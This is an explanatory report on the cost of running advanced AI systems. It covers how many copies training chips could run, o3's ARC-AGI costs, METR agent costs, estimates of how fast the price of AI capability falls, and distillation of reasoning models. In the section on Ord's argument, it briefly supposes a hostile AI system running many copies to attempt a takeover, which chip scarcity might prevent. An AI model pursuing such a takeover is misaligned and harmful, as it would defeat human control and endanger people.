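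The chips can run a million copies only if each uses less than about 6×10¹³ FLOP/s, which a language model might well do. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model trained with 5×10²⁶ FLOP has about 2 trillion parameters and is trained on about 41 trillion tokens. At Epoch AI's estimate of human thinking speed, one copy uses about 3.4×10¹³ FLOP/s, so the chips can run 1.9 million copies.

The number is so large because a model has to process far more text in training than any person does in a lifetime. A token takes about three times as much compute in training as in use, so chips that trained a model on 41 trillion tokens in 90 days can generate about 120 trillion in the next 90. A full-time employee thinking at 30,000 tokens an hour produces about 15 million in 90 days. The chips could therefore produce about as many tokens as eight million employees.

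These figures assume that the model uses about as many tokens as a person would. If each task takes 100 times as much inference, the 64,000 copies become 640, the $10 an hour becomes $1,000, and the 1.9 million copies become 19,000.

### Ord's argument that the first system may cost more than a person

In his February 2025 essay for Forethought, Ord accepts that under the older trend, in which developers mainly scaled up pre-training, the first human-level systems would probably have cost much less than human labour. Their developer could have sold the work at a large profit and used the money to rent chips for more copies. But a tenfold increase in inference can raise the cost of using the system by up to ten times. Ord thinks this could lead to a period in which human-level systems exist but cost more than the people they could replace.

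In an example Ord gave 80,000 Hours, AI needs to be two generations beyond GPT-4 to transform the world, and each generation takes 100 times more pre-training compute. If a developer gets the same improvement from inference instead, Ord estimates that every task costs 10,000 times as much, so a system that would have cost $1 an hour costs $10,000 an hour. This assumes that a tenfold increase in pre-training compute gives the same improvement as a tenfold increase in running costs. His 0.7 rule gives a similar increase in running costs, a factor of eight or nine, after allowing for the smaller model's cheaper tokens.

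However, performance plateaus limit how expensive the first human-level system can be. If performance stops improving at 1,000 times the normal amount of inference, nobody can build the $10,000 version, and the developer has to train a better model first. The human-level system then arrives later but costs less to run.

It would have some benefits if the first human-level system were expensive to run. Ord points out that safety researchers could study the system, and developers could demonstrate it to world leaders, before it had much effect on society. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, added that there might not be enough chips for a hostile system to run as many copies as it would need for a takeover. Ord expects the price to fall eventually.

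Ord and the people who expect cheap copies can agree on this arithmetic but disagree about how much inference the first capable system will use per task. The cost of earlier systems when they first reached a high level of performance is useful evidence on this question.

### What o3 cost on the ARC-AGI puzzles

OpenAI's o3 is the best-known case of a system that cost far more than a person when it first did well on a test. In each ARC-AGI puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles easy, but GPT-4o had scored only 5%. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, published results for a preview of o3 on 20 December 2024 in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. It ran o3 on 100 puzzles at two levels of compute and compared the cost with the roughly $5 per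 puzzle it had paid people.

| Attempts per puzzle | Score | Tokens per puzzle | Cost per puzzle | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | 335,000 | $26 | about 5 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | 57 million | $4,560 | about 900 |

Each attempt took about 56,000 tokens at both levels, so the extra money paid for more attempts, not longer reasoning. Ord told 80,000 Hours that the text o3 wrote for one puzzle was as long as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and that his ten-year-old could solve the puzzle in a couple of minutes.

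The dollar figures have changed twice since then. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted that the lower level had cost $6,677 for a separate set of 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. The higher level's cost was undisclosed, but it used 172 times the compute, so it would have cost roughly $3,000 a puzzle. In March 2025, ARC Prize switched to the prices of o1-pro, a much more expensive OpenAI model. This raised the estimate to about $30,000, as Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3 costs way, way more than you think*. In December 2025, ARC Prize switched again, to o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens, which gives the $4,560 in the table.

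All three estimates used the same number of tokens, but the assumed price per million tokens went from about $60 to $600 and then to $80. OpenAI never sold this version of o3, so nobody paid any of these prices. OpenAI's own cost was probably lower. At $2.20 per million tokens, roughly the cost of renting an H200 server at its peak output, 57 million tokens would cost about $125, which is still 25 times what a person cost.

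OpenAI never released the preview model that set the record. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the model OpenAI released that April scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it was a different model and that the preview's level of inference compute wasn't available in the product. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, but didn't train the released model on them directly. At high effort, the released model returned answers for only 37 of 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. That score is probably too high, because ARC Prize found that easier puzzles tended to finish first.

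Matching the o3 preview's performance is now cheap. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at $0.52 per puzzle. AnotherWrapper (2026), a site that tracks model prices, lists it at $15 per million output tokens, so $0.52 buys at most 35,000 tokens. Since the o3 preview, the price per token had fallen by a factor of about five and the number of tokens by a factor of at least 1,600. In August 2026, ARC Prize listed Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B at 87.5%, the same score as the o3 preview. That model has 27 billion parameters, so it fits in the memory of a single H100.

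Most of the saving therefore came from models that could solve the puzzles with much less text. This fits Ord's picture, in which a developer first reaches a level of performance with a lot of inference and later reaches it more cheaply through better training. But the puzzles are probably a favourable case, because they had been public for years and developers could train on similar ones. The price of using AI for ordinary work may not fall as fast.

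The episode also gives some support to people who expect cheap copies. With only six attempts per puzzle, o3 scored 15 times as high as GPT-4o, and ARC Prize wrote that giving GPT-4 more compute could not have produced these results. Much of the gain came from OpenAI's improvements to the model. The last 12 points of o3's score accounted for nearly all of the cost.

### What agents cost on METR's tasks

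Performance on puzzles that take a few minutes is weak evidence about performance in a job. METR's tests are closer to a job because they include software tasks that take people hours. METR reports each agent's 50% time horizon, which is how long people need to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. These horizons have grown exponentially for years, and forecasters often extend the trend to predict when agents will be able to do a week's or a year's work.

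Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) estimates what that work would cost. METR gives each agent compute until its performance stops improving and doesn't try to save money, so its total spending is a poor measure of the minimum cost of a result. Ord instead used a METR chart of the time horizon each model reached at different budgets per task. He divided the budget by the horizon to get an hourly cost and compared it with $120 an hour for a human software engineer.

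Each model has a budget at which its hourly cost is lowest. Above that budget, each extra minute of time horizon costs more than the one before. The lowest hourly cost ranged from $0.40, for xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to $40 for o3. The models were much more expensive near the limit of their abilities. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour where its performance began to level off, and o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half.

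GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or about $10 and $240 per task. The longer task cost about 25 times as much, though it was less than three times as long. Agents also fail half the tasks whose length equals their time horizon. If o3's attempts were independent, completing a 90-minute task would take two attempts on average and cost about $1,050, compared with $180 for the engineer.

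Ord also found that models with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their cheapest point and near their limit. He calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and expects the practical use of agents to fall further and further behind METR's trend.

The evidence has several weaknesses, some of which Ord acknowledges. The chart covered only a few models. The most expensive ones were from OpenAI, and METR had estimated their prices from o1's, so their costs may be several times too high. A later METR chart that counted tokens instead of dollars showed a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the others. Ord also didn't plot hourly cost against release date, which would have tested his conclusion more directly.

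Dividing a budget by a time horizon can also overstate the cost of a typical task, because the budget is only the most an agent may spend. Suppose an agent usually finishes a two-hour task for $5 but needs up to $240 for some eight-hour tasks, and its successes on the longer tasks raise its measured horizon to two hours. Ord's method would divide the $240 budget by two hours and give a cost of $120 an hour, although the two-hour tasks cost $2.50 an hour. METR found that most successful runs are cheap, which suggests that this kind of overstatement happens often.

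### Doing larger tasks or spending more on each one

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks people often confuse two reasons for rising inference bills. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, he points out that an agent may use more compute either to do work that would also take a person longer or to do the same amount of work as before. Only the second makes AI more expensive relative to a person.

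Suppose an engineer costs $100 an hour and an agent completes a one-hour task for $3. If the agent's cost grows in proportion to the length of the task, an eight-hour task costs $24, and the ratio of the agent's cost to the engineer's stays at 0.03. Greenblatt expects this pattern for tasks well within a model's ability. Beyond that, he expects each further gain to take more compute than the last. In his example for work that is easy to check, doubling the time horizon takes eight times the inference. The table compares the two patterns.

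| Length of task for a person | Engineer's cost | Agent's cost, proportional | Cost ratio | Agent's cost, eight times per doubling | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $100 | $3 | 0.03 | $3 | 0.03 |
| 2 hours | $200 | $6 | 0.03 | $24 | 0.12 |
| 4 hours | $400 | $12 | 0.03 | $192 | 0.48 |
| 8 hours | $800 | $24 | 0.03 | $1,536 | 1.9 |

In both cases, the agent costs more to run as tasks get longer. In the first, a developer can keep lengthening tasks indefinitely without making the agent less competitive. In the second, the agent becomes more expensive than the engineer at a task length between four and eight hours, and further progress has to come from a better model.

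The o3 preview is a pure example of spending more on the same work, because the puzzles didn't change between the two runs.

Greenblatt thinks most progress on agents in 2025 came from better models doing larger tasks at about the same fraction of human cost. He makes an exception for some results, such as AI systems' gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably relied on much more inference. His charts illustrate the idea with invented data, so they aren't evidence for his claim about 2025.

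Ord uses the same standard. He writes that if tasks become three times longer each year and also cost three times more, agents stay equally competitive with people. So he and Greenblatt disagree about the data. A reader of Greenblatt's post suggested settling this by checking whether inference costs double faster than time horizons do. If horizons double every four months and the cost per task doubles every three months, the ratio of agent cost to human cost doubles every year. An agent that starts at 3% of human cost would then pass 100% in about five years.

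Failed attempts can also raise the cost ratio. *Agent economics*, a back-of-the-envelope model that its author has since revised, combines inference costs with Ord's idea that an agent's reliability has a half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of its one-hour tasks, a quarter of its two-hour tasks and one in 256 of its eight-hour tasks. If it starts again after every failure, the average number of attempts it needs to finish a task doubles with each extra hour of task length.

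At $3 per hour of work attempted, such an agent is cheaper than the $100-an-hour engineer only on tasks shorter than about five hours. Halving its price extends that limit by one hour, while doubling its half-life extends it to about ten hours, so reliability matters much more than price for long jobs. The model probably overstates the cost of work that an agent can save and check in stages, because a failure then loses only the latest stage.

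### What to look for on release

An observer should start with the cost ratio at the setting that produced the headline result. If the developer publishes a record score without its cost, as happened with o3's higher level, the result may be a demonstration that is too expensive to repeat. Public rankings can omit such systems. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, which would exclude the $456,000 run behind o3's 87.5%.

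The next check is how well the same model performs with less inference. ARC Prize plots a model's score against its cost at each reasoning level. If the model can still do the job at low effort, most of its ability comes from training, and the chips that trained it can run many copies. If it succeeds only at the highest effort or after hundreds of attempts, the first copies will be few and expensive.

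A test on tasks of different lengths would show which of Greenblatt's two cases applies. The observer can calculate the cost ratio, including failures, for tasks that take a person one, four and sixteen hours. A steady ratio means that bills are rising because the tasks are larger. If the ratio rises with length, the agent will become too expensive at some task length, which the observer can roughly estimate from the results. Rerunning tasks that the previous model could already do also helps. If the new model needs fewer tokens for them, its higher total bill comes from attempting harder work.

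Some of this information can be available on the day a model is released. *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports tests that Artificial Analysis ran before OpenAI released the models. The largest model, Sol, scored 59 on the Intelligence Index, one point below Claude Fable 5, at about a third of the cost. The smallest, Luna, scored 51 and cost about 80% less per task than Sol. When cheaper models in the same family score this close to the largest, an employer may need the expensive one for only a few tasks.

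A low list price may not mean that a system is cheap to run. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) argues that AI companies are attracting users with low prices that won't last. It quotes May Habib, who runs the AI company Writer and expects the big developers to raise prices after they go public. A high list price doesn't prove that a system is expensive to run, either. Estimating the chip cost from the number of tokens and the size of the model avoids both problems. For a model with public weights, the prices of competing hosts are a better guide than the developer's list price, since the hosts don't have to recover the cost of training.

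Finally, an observer should check whether customers can buy the version that achieved the result, and how much they can use it. Customers could never buy that version of o3. Tight usage limits suggest that each copy needs a lot of chips, although developers also restrict access for safety reasons.

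## Projecting how fast the price of a fixed capability falls

If the first AI system that can do a job is too expensive for an employer, the wait for an affordable one depends on how fast the price of a fixed capability falls. By most estimates, that price falls twofold to tenfold a year. After three years, a task that cost $1,000 would cost $125 if the price halved each year and $1 if it fell tenfold each year.

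### What makes the price fall

Five quantities determine what a customer pays for a task:

price per task = tokens per task × FLOP per token × chip rent per FLOP ÷ share of peak performance achieved × markup

The rent per FLOP is what one operation would cost on a chip running at peak speed. The markup is the price divided by the cost of running the chips. The quantities multiply, so their improvements do too. If each improves 1.5-fold in a year, the price of the task falls 7.6-fold.

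Cheaper chips probably explain only a small part of the fall. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a news article on Epoch AI's research, reports that the price of computing fell about 1.5-fold a year from 1940 to 2001. At that rate, compute that rents for $3 today would cost $2 next year, and a 13-fold fall would take more than six years. Rents can also rise temporarily when chips are scarce.

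Engineers also get more tokens out of the same chips, partly by reducing the time chips spend waiting for memory. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them in one pass, so reading the weights once can produce several tokens. Epoch AI also mentions compressing the stored context, which frees memory for handling more requests at once.

Smaller models can match the ability of earlier, larger ones. In a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT call the number of active parameters the most important factor in the price of serving a model. Developers can reduce that number by training a small model on far more data than usual, by sending each token through fewer of a model's parameters, or by distillation, which trains a small model on a stronger one's outputs.

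Newer models can also solve the same problems with less text. Epoch AI gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very difficult, original mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini, set to high reasoning effort, wrote about 43 million tokens to reach roughly 27% accuracy. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same accuracy at low effort with about 5 million tokens. Token use fell by a factor of 8.6, but the cost fell only about threefold because each GPT-5.2 token cost nearly three times as much. A threefold fall in eight months is equivalent to about a fivefold fall per year.

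The causes can work against one another. Epoch AI notes that models are getting better at reasoning within a single step, without writing it out. This saves tokens, but it may require larger models, which make each token more expensive.

The markup can change without any technical progress. The only developer at some level of performance can charge a premium until a competitor catches up. Competition then pushes the price towards the cost of running the chips, and this part of the fall ends when the price reaches that cost. Technical improvements can continue for much longer, so a forecaster needs to know how much of a past fall came from them and how much from a shrinking markup.

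Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the two by studying models with public weights, since competition among hosts should keep the lowest price close to the running cost. They used mid-2025 prices for both older and newer models, so all the models ran on current chips, which removed most of the effect of cheaper hardware. They also used prices per token, which leave out any change in the number of tokens per task. The remaining fall should come mostly from smaller models and more efficient use of the chips.

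The estimated rate of decline depends on the method. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the lowest price in each group fell 7- to 28-fold a year, or 11.8-fold on average. When they included models other than the cheapest and adjusted for each model's score, the fall was only 3- to 4-fold. They settled on 3- to 10-fold a year and attribute much of the faster fall in the wider market to competition. Input prices fell almost twice as fast as output prices, which helps buyers of reasoning models less because these models produce so much output.

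### The price of a benchmark score

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), published for Epoch AI, gives the fastest of the recent estimates, a fall of about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The estimate covers the years since 2023 and five benchmarks: two of mathematics problems, one of science questions, and two of chess and other game puzzles.

For any benchmark score, the method finds the cheapest model that had reached it by each date. The cost accounts for both the number of tokens the model used and the price per token, so it covers all five causes, including any change in the markup. Pplware points out that the method assumes customers always switch to the cheapest option for each task.

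Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, describe one of the steepest price falls. OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. The scores are scaled so that guessing gets 0%, so 75% corresponds to 81.25% correct answers. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall. Over 18 months, that is about 80-fold a year, six times the average factor for the five benchmarks. A forecast based on this example would be very different from one based on the FrontierMath example.

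Prices fell 39% to 43% a quarter on the game puzzles, or 7- to 10-fold a year, and 50% to 52% a quarter on mathematics, or 16- to 19-fold a year. The rate depended more on how long ago a model had first reached a given score than on the task. Just after a model first reached a score, the price of that score fell 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later it was falling 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year.

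Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge extra for a new level of performance before competitors catch up. According to Pplware, Epoch AI didn't test this explanation, and the price decline slowed with age on only three of the five benchmarks. Even so, applying the 13-fold average for many years to a capability that exists today would be a mistake.

### Why other estimates differ

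Another MIT study, *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), found that the price of a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Over the same period, the cost of running benchmarks on the most capable models, known as frontier models, rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The two trends are compatible because frontier models reach higher scores, often by writing much more text. A firm that always buys the best model may therefore see its bills rise even as last year's performance gets cheaper.

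Anthropic's newest models show the same pattern on a small scale. According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 cost $3.69 per task on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, up from $3.14 for its predecessor, Fable 5. The cost rose even though Anthropic had cut its price for storing input by 75%. These figures apparently come from an older version of the index than the $7.63 that TRT Haber reported for Fable 5.1, so they are useful only for comparing the two models.

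An older analysis by Epoch AI found that prices fell much faster, by 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the benchmark and score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The fastest falls all happened in the most recent year of data, and Epoch AI doubted that they would last.

That analysis used prices per million tokens, so it did not account for changes in how many tokens a task takes. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2 did the same work as o4-mini for a third of the cost, but by that measure it would have looked nearly three times as expensive. In February 2026, Epoch AI wrote that these older results were not ideal evidence and were probably unusually vulnerable to benchmark contamination, which happens when a model has seen the test questions in training.

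The slowest estimates come from Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, who collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers and matched them with benchmark scores. Zhu measured the fall over 2025 and 2026 in three ways:

- Following the same models over time, as statistical agencies do for software, gave a fall of about 10% a year.
- Adjusting for the quality of the models on sale gave a fall of about 52% a year, or 2.1-fold.
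- Counting the price per completed task gave no fall at all, because reasoning models raised the number of tokens faster than token prices fell.

The first result applies to a customer who never switches models. Developers of proprietary models rarely cut the price of an old model and usually release a better or cheaper one instead. Customers have to move to a new model to get most of the savings, so a firm that tests every new model on its own work before switching will get them late.

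The 2.1-fold figure is probably so far below 13-fold because Zhu followed prices across the market, while Roodman followed only the cheapest model at each score. If one developer releases a bargain model and everyone else keeps their prices, Roodman's price drops immediately but Zhu's hardly moves.

Zhu's result for completed tasks applies only to the period in which the price per task could be measured, and it may also depend on which months that period covers. A period that starts just before reasoning models spread would include a large jump in tokens per task, while a later one would exclude it and could show a falling price.

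| Estimate | Price measured | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman | Cheapest model at a given score, tokens included | 13-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | The same, two years after a model first reached the score | 4.7-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, *The Price of Progress* | Running a benchmark at a given score | 5- to 10-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, LessWrong post | Tokens from models with public weights, at equal quality | 3- to 10-fold |
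| Epoch AI, older analysis | Tokens from the cheapest model at a given score | 9- to 900-fold |
| Zhu, adjusted for quality | Tokens across the market, at equal quality | 2.1-fold |
| Zhu, completed tasks | Tokens multiplied by the number each task takes | No fall |

### Why the price of work may fall more slowly

Benchmark contamination can make a price appear to fall faster than it does. A small model that has seen the questions may answer them correctly with little reasoning, and so set a record low price without having the ability the score is supposed to measure. When Zhu removed the benchmarks that an audit had flagged as contaminated, the ranking of the models hardly changed, scoring 0.998 where 1 means an identical order. But the yearly fall in price changed by 0.49 log points, which would turn the 2.1-fold fall into one of about 1.3-fold or 3.4-fold, depending on the direction of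 the change.

The price index depends on the gaps between the models' scores, so it can move even when their ranking stays the same. If contamination raises a cheap model's score almost to that of an expensive one, the cheap model seems to offer nearly the same quality for much less money.

Cheap models may also do worse on real work than their scores suggest, even when no one trained them on the test. Epoch AI says heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. Part of the measured fall in price may therefore not carry over to tasks that differ from those in the tests.

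Even a perfect substitute doesn't reduce the cost of checking. A reader who commented on Roodman and Bye's article under the name Mira argued that the price of completed work includes retries and a person's approval, so it should fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. The earlier example of a $28 task supports this. Each attempt cost $4, checking it cost $10, and half the attempts succeeded. If the price of an attempt falls 13-fold to 31 cents, a finished task costs $20.62, and after another 13-fold fall it costs $20.05. Making the model 169 times cheaper over two years therefore reduces the cost of the task by only 28%.

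If the cheaper model is also less reliable, the saving can disappear. At 31 cents an attempt and a 40% success rate, the task costs about $26. Below a success rate of about 37%, the task costs more than with the old model.

Epoch AI thinks a model below some minimum number of parameters is probably too small to be a good general agent, however its developer distils it. Nobody knows what that minimum is. If the smallest model that can do a job today has 30 billion active parameters and the minimum is 10 billion, shrinking the model can cut the price by at most another factor of three. Any further fall has to come from the other causes.

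Some of today's prices may also be too low to last. Nils Lehr, in another comment on Roodman and Bye's article, asked how much of the fall comes from investors covering AI companies' losses. If developers sell below cost, part of the past fall came from a subsidy, and prices could rise when that subsidy ends.

The newest capabilities have no price history, because measuring a fall requires a second model that reaches the same level at a lower price. A level that only one model has reached has a single price, and Epoch AI's own tasks have none, because no model met the standard for employees. Roodman's data cover only about three years and come from benchmarks made up of questions and puzzles with answers that a computer can check. The price of doing a job that takes a person weeks could follow a different path. It could fall faster at first, since prices on the benchmarks fell most quickly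 when the performance was new.

### Projecting a price

The rate of decline should apply only to the part of the cost that comes from the model:

cost after t years = (cost of one attempt ÷ Fᵗ + cost of checking) ÷ success rate

F is the factor by which the price falls each year, such as 5 for a fivefold fall. The cost of one attempt should come from running the system on the actual job and counting every token it uses. If no system can do the job yet, a forecaster first has to estimate a starting price from the compute such a system is likely to need.

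For a capability that a system has only just reached, a careful forecast would have the price fall 3- to 10-fold a year for the first two years, with 5-fold as the middle value. After that, a fall of 2- to 5-fold a year is more reasonable, with 3-fold as the middle value. For a capability that is already two years old, the lower range applies from the start.

These ranges are judgements, but the estimates above support each end. Tenfold is the top of both the range in *The Price of Progress* and the rough 5- to 10-fold range that Epoch AI gave in February. Threefold is the low end of what Gundlach and colleagues found for technical progress alone, which can continue after competition has removed most of the markup. The later range runs from Zhu's 2.1-fold to the 4.7-fold that Roodman and Bye found for two-year-old scores.

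The table applies the ranges to a system that costs $1,000 per attempt today. The last column uses the 13-fold average throughout.

| Time from now | Slow | Middle | Fast | 13-fold every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $333 | $200 | $100 | $77 |
| 2 years | $111 | $40 | $10 | $6 |
| 3 years | $56 | $13 | $2 | $0.46 |

The slow and fast cases differ by a factor of 28 after three years, so a forecast of a single price that far ahead is much more precise than the evidence allows.

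The best rate to use within the range depends on the job. Rates near the upper end suit work that resembles a benchmark, such as programming with automatic tests, for a customer who can change models easily. Rates near the lower end suit work that needs judgement, or a firm that takes months to approve a new model. A forecaster might also run the calculation with a constant price, to see whether the conclusion depends on a fall.

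The yearly price falls already include the effects of cheaper chips, smaller models and shorter answers, so a forecaster who adds a separate allowance for any of these counts the same improvement twice. This also applies to larger training runs. In the earlier example of a job that needs 10²⁸ FLOP of effective training compute, training a model with ten times as much compute cut the cost of an hour's work from $110 to $13. Applying a fivefold yearly fall on top of that would count part of the same progress again.

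A falling price also doesn't mean that the same chips can do proportionally more work, because lower chip rents and smaller markups cut the price of a task without cutting the compute it uses. If the price falls tenfold in a year, and lower rents account for a factor of 1.5 and smaller markups for 1.3, then compute per task has fallen only about fivefold. The chips that ran 1,000 copies of the system could then run about 5,000, not 10,000.

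## Distilling an expensive reasoning model into a cheaper one

In distillation, an expensive model, the teacher, solves many problems, and the developer trains a cheaper model, the student, on the solutions. The developer can start this as soon as the expensive model works, but can't do much about some other causes of falling prices, such as cheaper chips.

### From solved problems to a trained student

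The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Collect problems of the kind the student should learn to solve, preferably ones it still gets wrong.
2. Run the teacher on each problem, often several times, and save everything it writes, including its reasoning.
3. Discard the solutions that fail a check, such as a known answer or a program's automatic tests.
4. Train the student to predict the saved text token by token. This is called supervised fine-tuning, and it works like pre-training on far less text.
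5. Test the student on problems unlike the ones it trained on.

The student is normally a pre-trained model, often one that another company has published. Pre-training has already given it a great deal of knowledge, so fine-tuning mostly has to change how it works through problems.

The last step is easy to do badly, because test questions may have leaked into the training data, and a student trained on similar questions may do well only on that kind of question. Researchers therefore remove training questions that share phrases with the test, and more careful researchers also set aside whole benchmarks until they have finished designing the training data.

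### Why the reasoning teaches more than the answer

Every answer on the AIME maths exam is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a student model trained only on questions and answers gets about 10 bits of information per problem and no hint of how to reach the answer. A written solution has thousands of tokens, and the student learns to predict each one from those before it. Most steps in the solution are small enough for a weak model to learn. The student also picks up habits, such as checking a result or going back after a mistake, that it can use on other problems.

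Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, trained a successful student on 1,000 solutions, of which an automatic grader judged only 53.6% correct. This suggests that wrong solutions can be useful and that students don't mainly learn answers.

Failed attempts can also teach agents. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, fine-tuned students on trajectories, which are records of an agent's commands and the computer's responses. They then tested them on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 difficult tasks done by typing commands. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 16.1% after training on 2,500 failed attempts by the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2, and 15.5% after training on 8,100 successful attempts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A student with 8 billion parameters learned much less from the failures and scored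 3.5%.

Yang and colleagues then removed from the training signal the steps in which the teacher inspected files and checked its own work. The larger student's score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%, although the training data still showed how the teacher solved each task.

A student model trained to copy long reasoning also writes long reasoning, so this kind of distillation lowers the cost of each token but not necessarily the number of tokens per task.

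### The distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known example. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning, then used it to generate 800,000 training samples. DeepSeek fine-tuned six published models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on these samples, without further reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of problems that R1 and five of the fine-tuned models solved on the first attempt, with GPT-4o for comparison. LiveCodeBench is a programming test.

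| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama student | 70 billion | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
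| GPT-4o | not public | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The students save less computation than their parameter counts suggest. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them on each token. The students are dense models, as *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes, so they use all their parameters on every token. The 70-billion-parameter student therefore does almost twice as much arithmetic per token as R1, and the 32-billion student does nearly as much as R1. Both still save memory. At one byte per parameter, R1 needs at least nine H100s, while the 32-billion student fits on one. The 7-billion student cuts the arithmetic about fivefold but scores 24 points lower on the maths exam.

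DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could reach the same level without a teacher. It trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. The trained model solved 47.0% of the AIME problems, compared with 72.6% for the distilled version. In early experiments with 7-billion and 16-billion-parameter models, reinforcement learning produced no meaningful improvement because the models began repeating themselves as their answers got longer. A small model can copy good ways of reasoning from a large one, but it seems to have much more difficulty finding them itself.

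### How little data can be enough

Muennighoff and colleagues wanted to know how few examples a student model needs. They collected 59,029 questions and had a Google reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, solve them. They dropped every question that either of two Qwen models could already answer, then picked 1,000 from 50 subject areas, favouring those with long solutions. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 7 chip-hours, which would cost about $21 at $3 per chip-hour.

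The student solved 50.0% of the AIME problems, up from 26.7% before training, while the teacher solved 60.0%. The student's score rose to 56.7% when the researchers extended its reasoning by adding the word "Wait" each time it was about to stop. Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 chip-hours and gave a score of 53.3%, while training on 1,000 examples picked at random gave 36.7%.

The exam has only 30 problems, so the difference between 50.0% and 53.3% is one problem. A more informative comparison is with DeepSeek's student of the same size, which trained on 800 times as many examples and scored 72.6%. More data probably does help, although the two students also had different teachers. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that their model had already seen a lot of reasoning in pre-training and that the 1,000 examples only activated this ability. If so, $21 is the price of bringing out an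 ability the student already had, and training it for an unfamiliar job would cost more.

### Distilling agents

An agent has to act, read the result and decide what to do next, sometimes over hundreds of steps. The best open work on distilling agents in 2026 uses much larger data sets than s1 did. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) uses about 430,000 trajectories, most of them from Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

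*OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 100,000 trajectories. The model's score rose from 29.1% to 54.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs in public software projects, and from 7.5% to 26.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Its average on five other benchmarks, which the team had kept out of the design process, rose from 24.6% to 46.7%. It improved from 6.8% to 47.8% on tasks with medical records, but only from 28.9% to 32.4% on a test of editing code in several programming languages.

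The highest-scoring agent isn't always the best teacher. Yang and colleagues gave four teachers the same tasks and kept 8,100 successful trajectories from each. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the four on Terminal-Bench 2.0 (69.4%) but produced the weakest students, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored lowest (39.3%) and produced the strongest. DeepSeek averaged 7.3 turns to Claude's 3.8 because it kept looking at files before changing them and checking them afterwards, which a student can imitate more easily than a short sequence of correct commands. A developer should therefore train a small trial student on each candidate teacher's output before paying for the full data set.

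Developers can also combine distillation with reinforcement learning. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) reports 63.5% on SWE-bench Verified for a model trained with both, so the score doesn't reflect distillation alone. The model has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion per token, so it does about a tenth of the arithmetic of a dense 32-billion-parameter model.

### A model that trains its own successor

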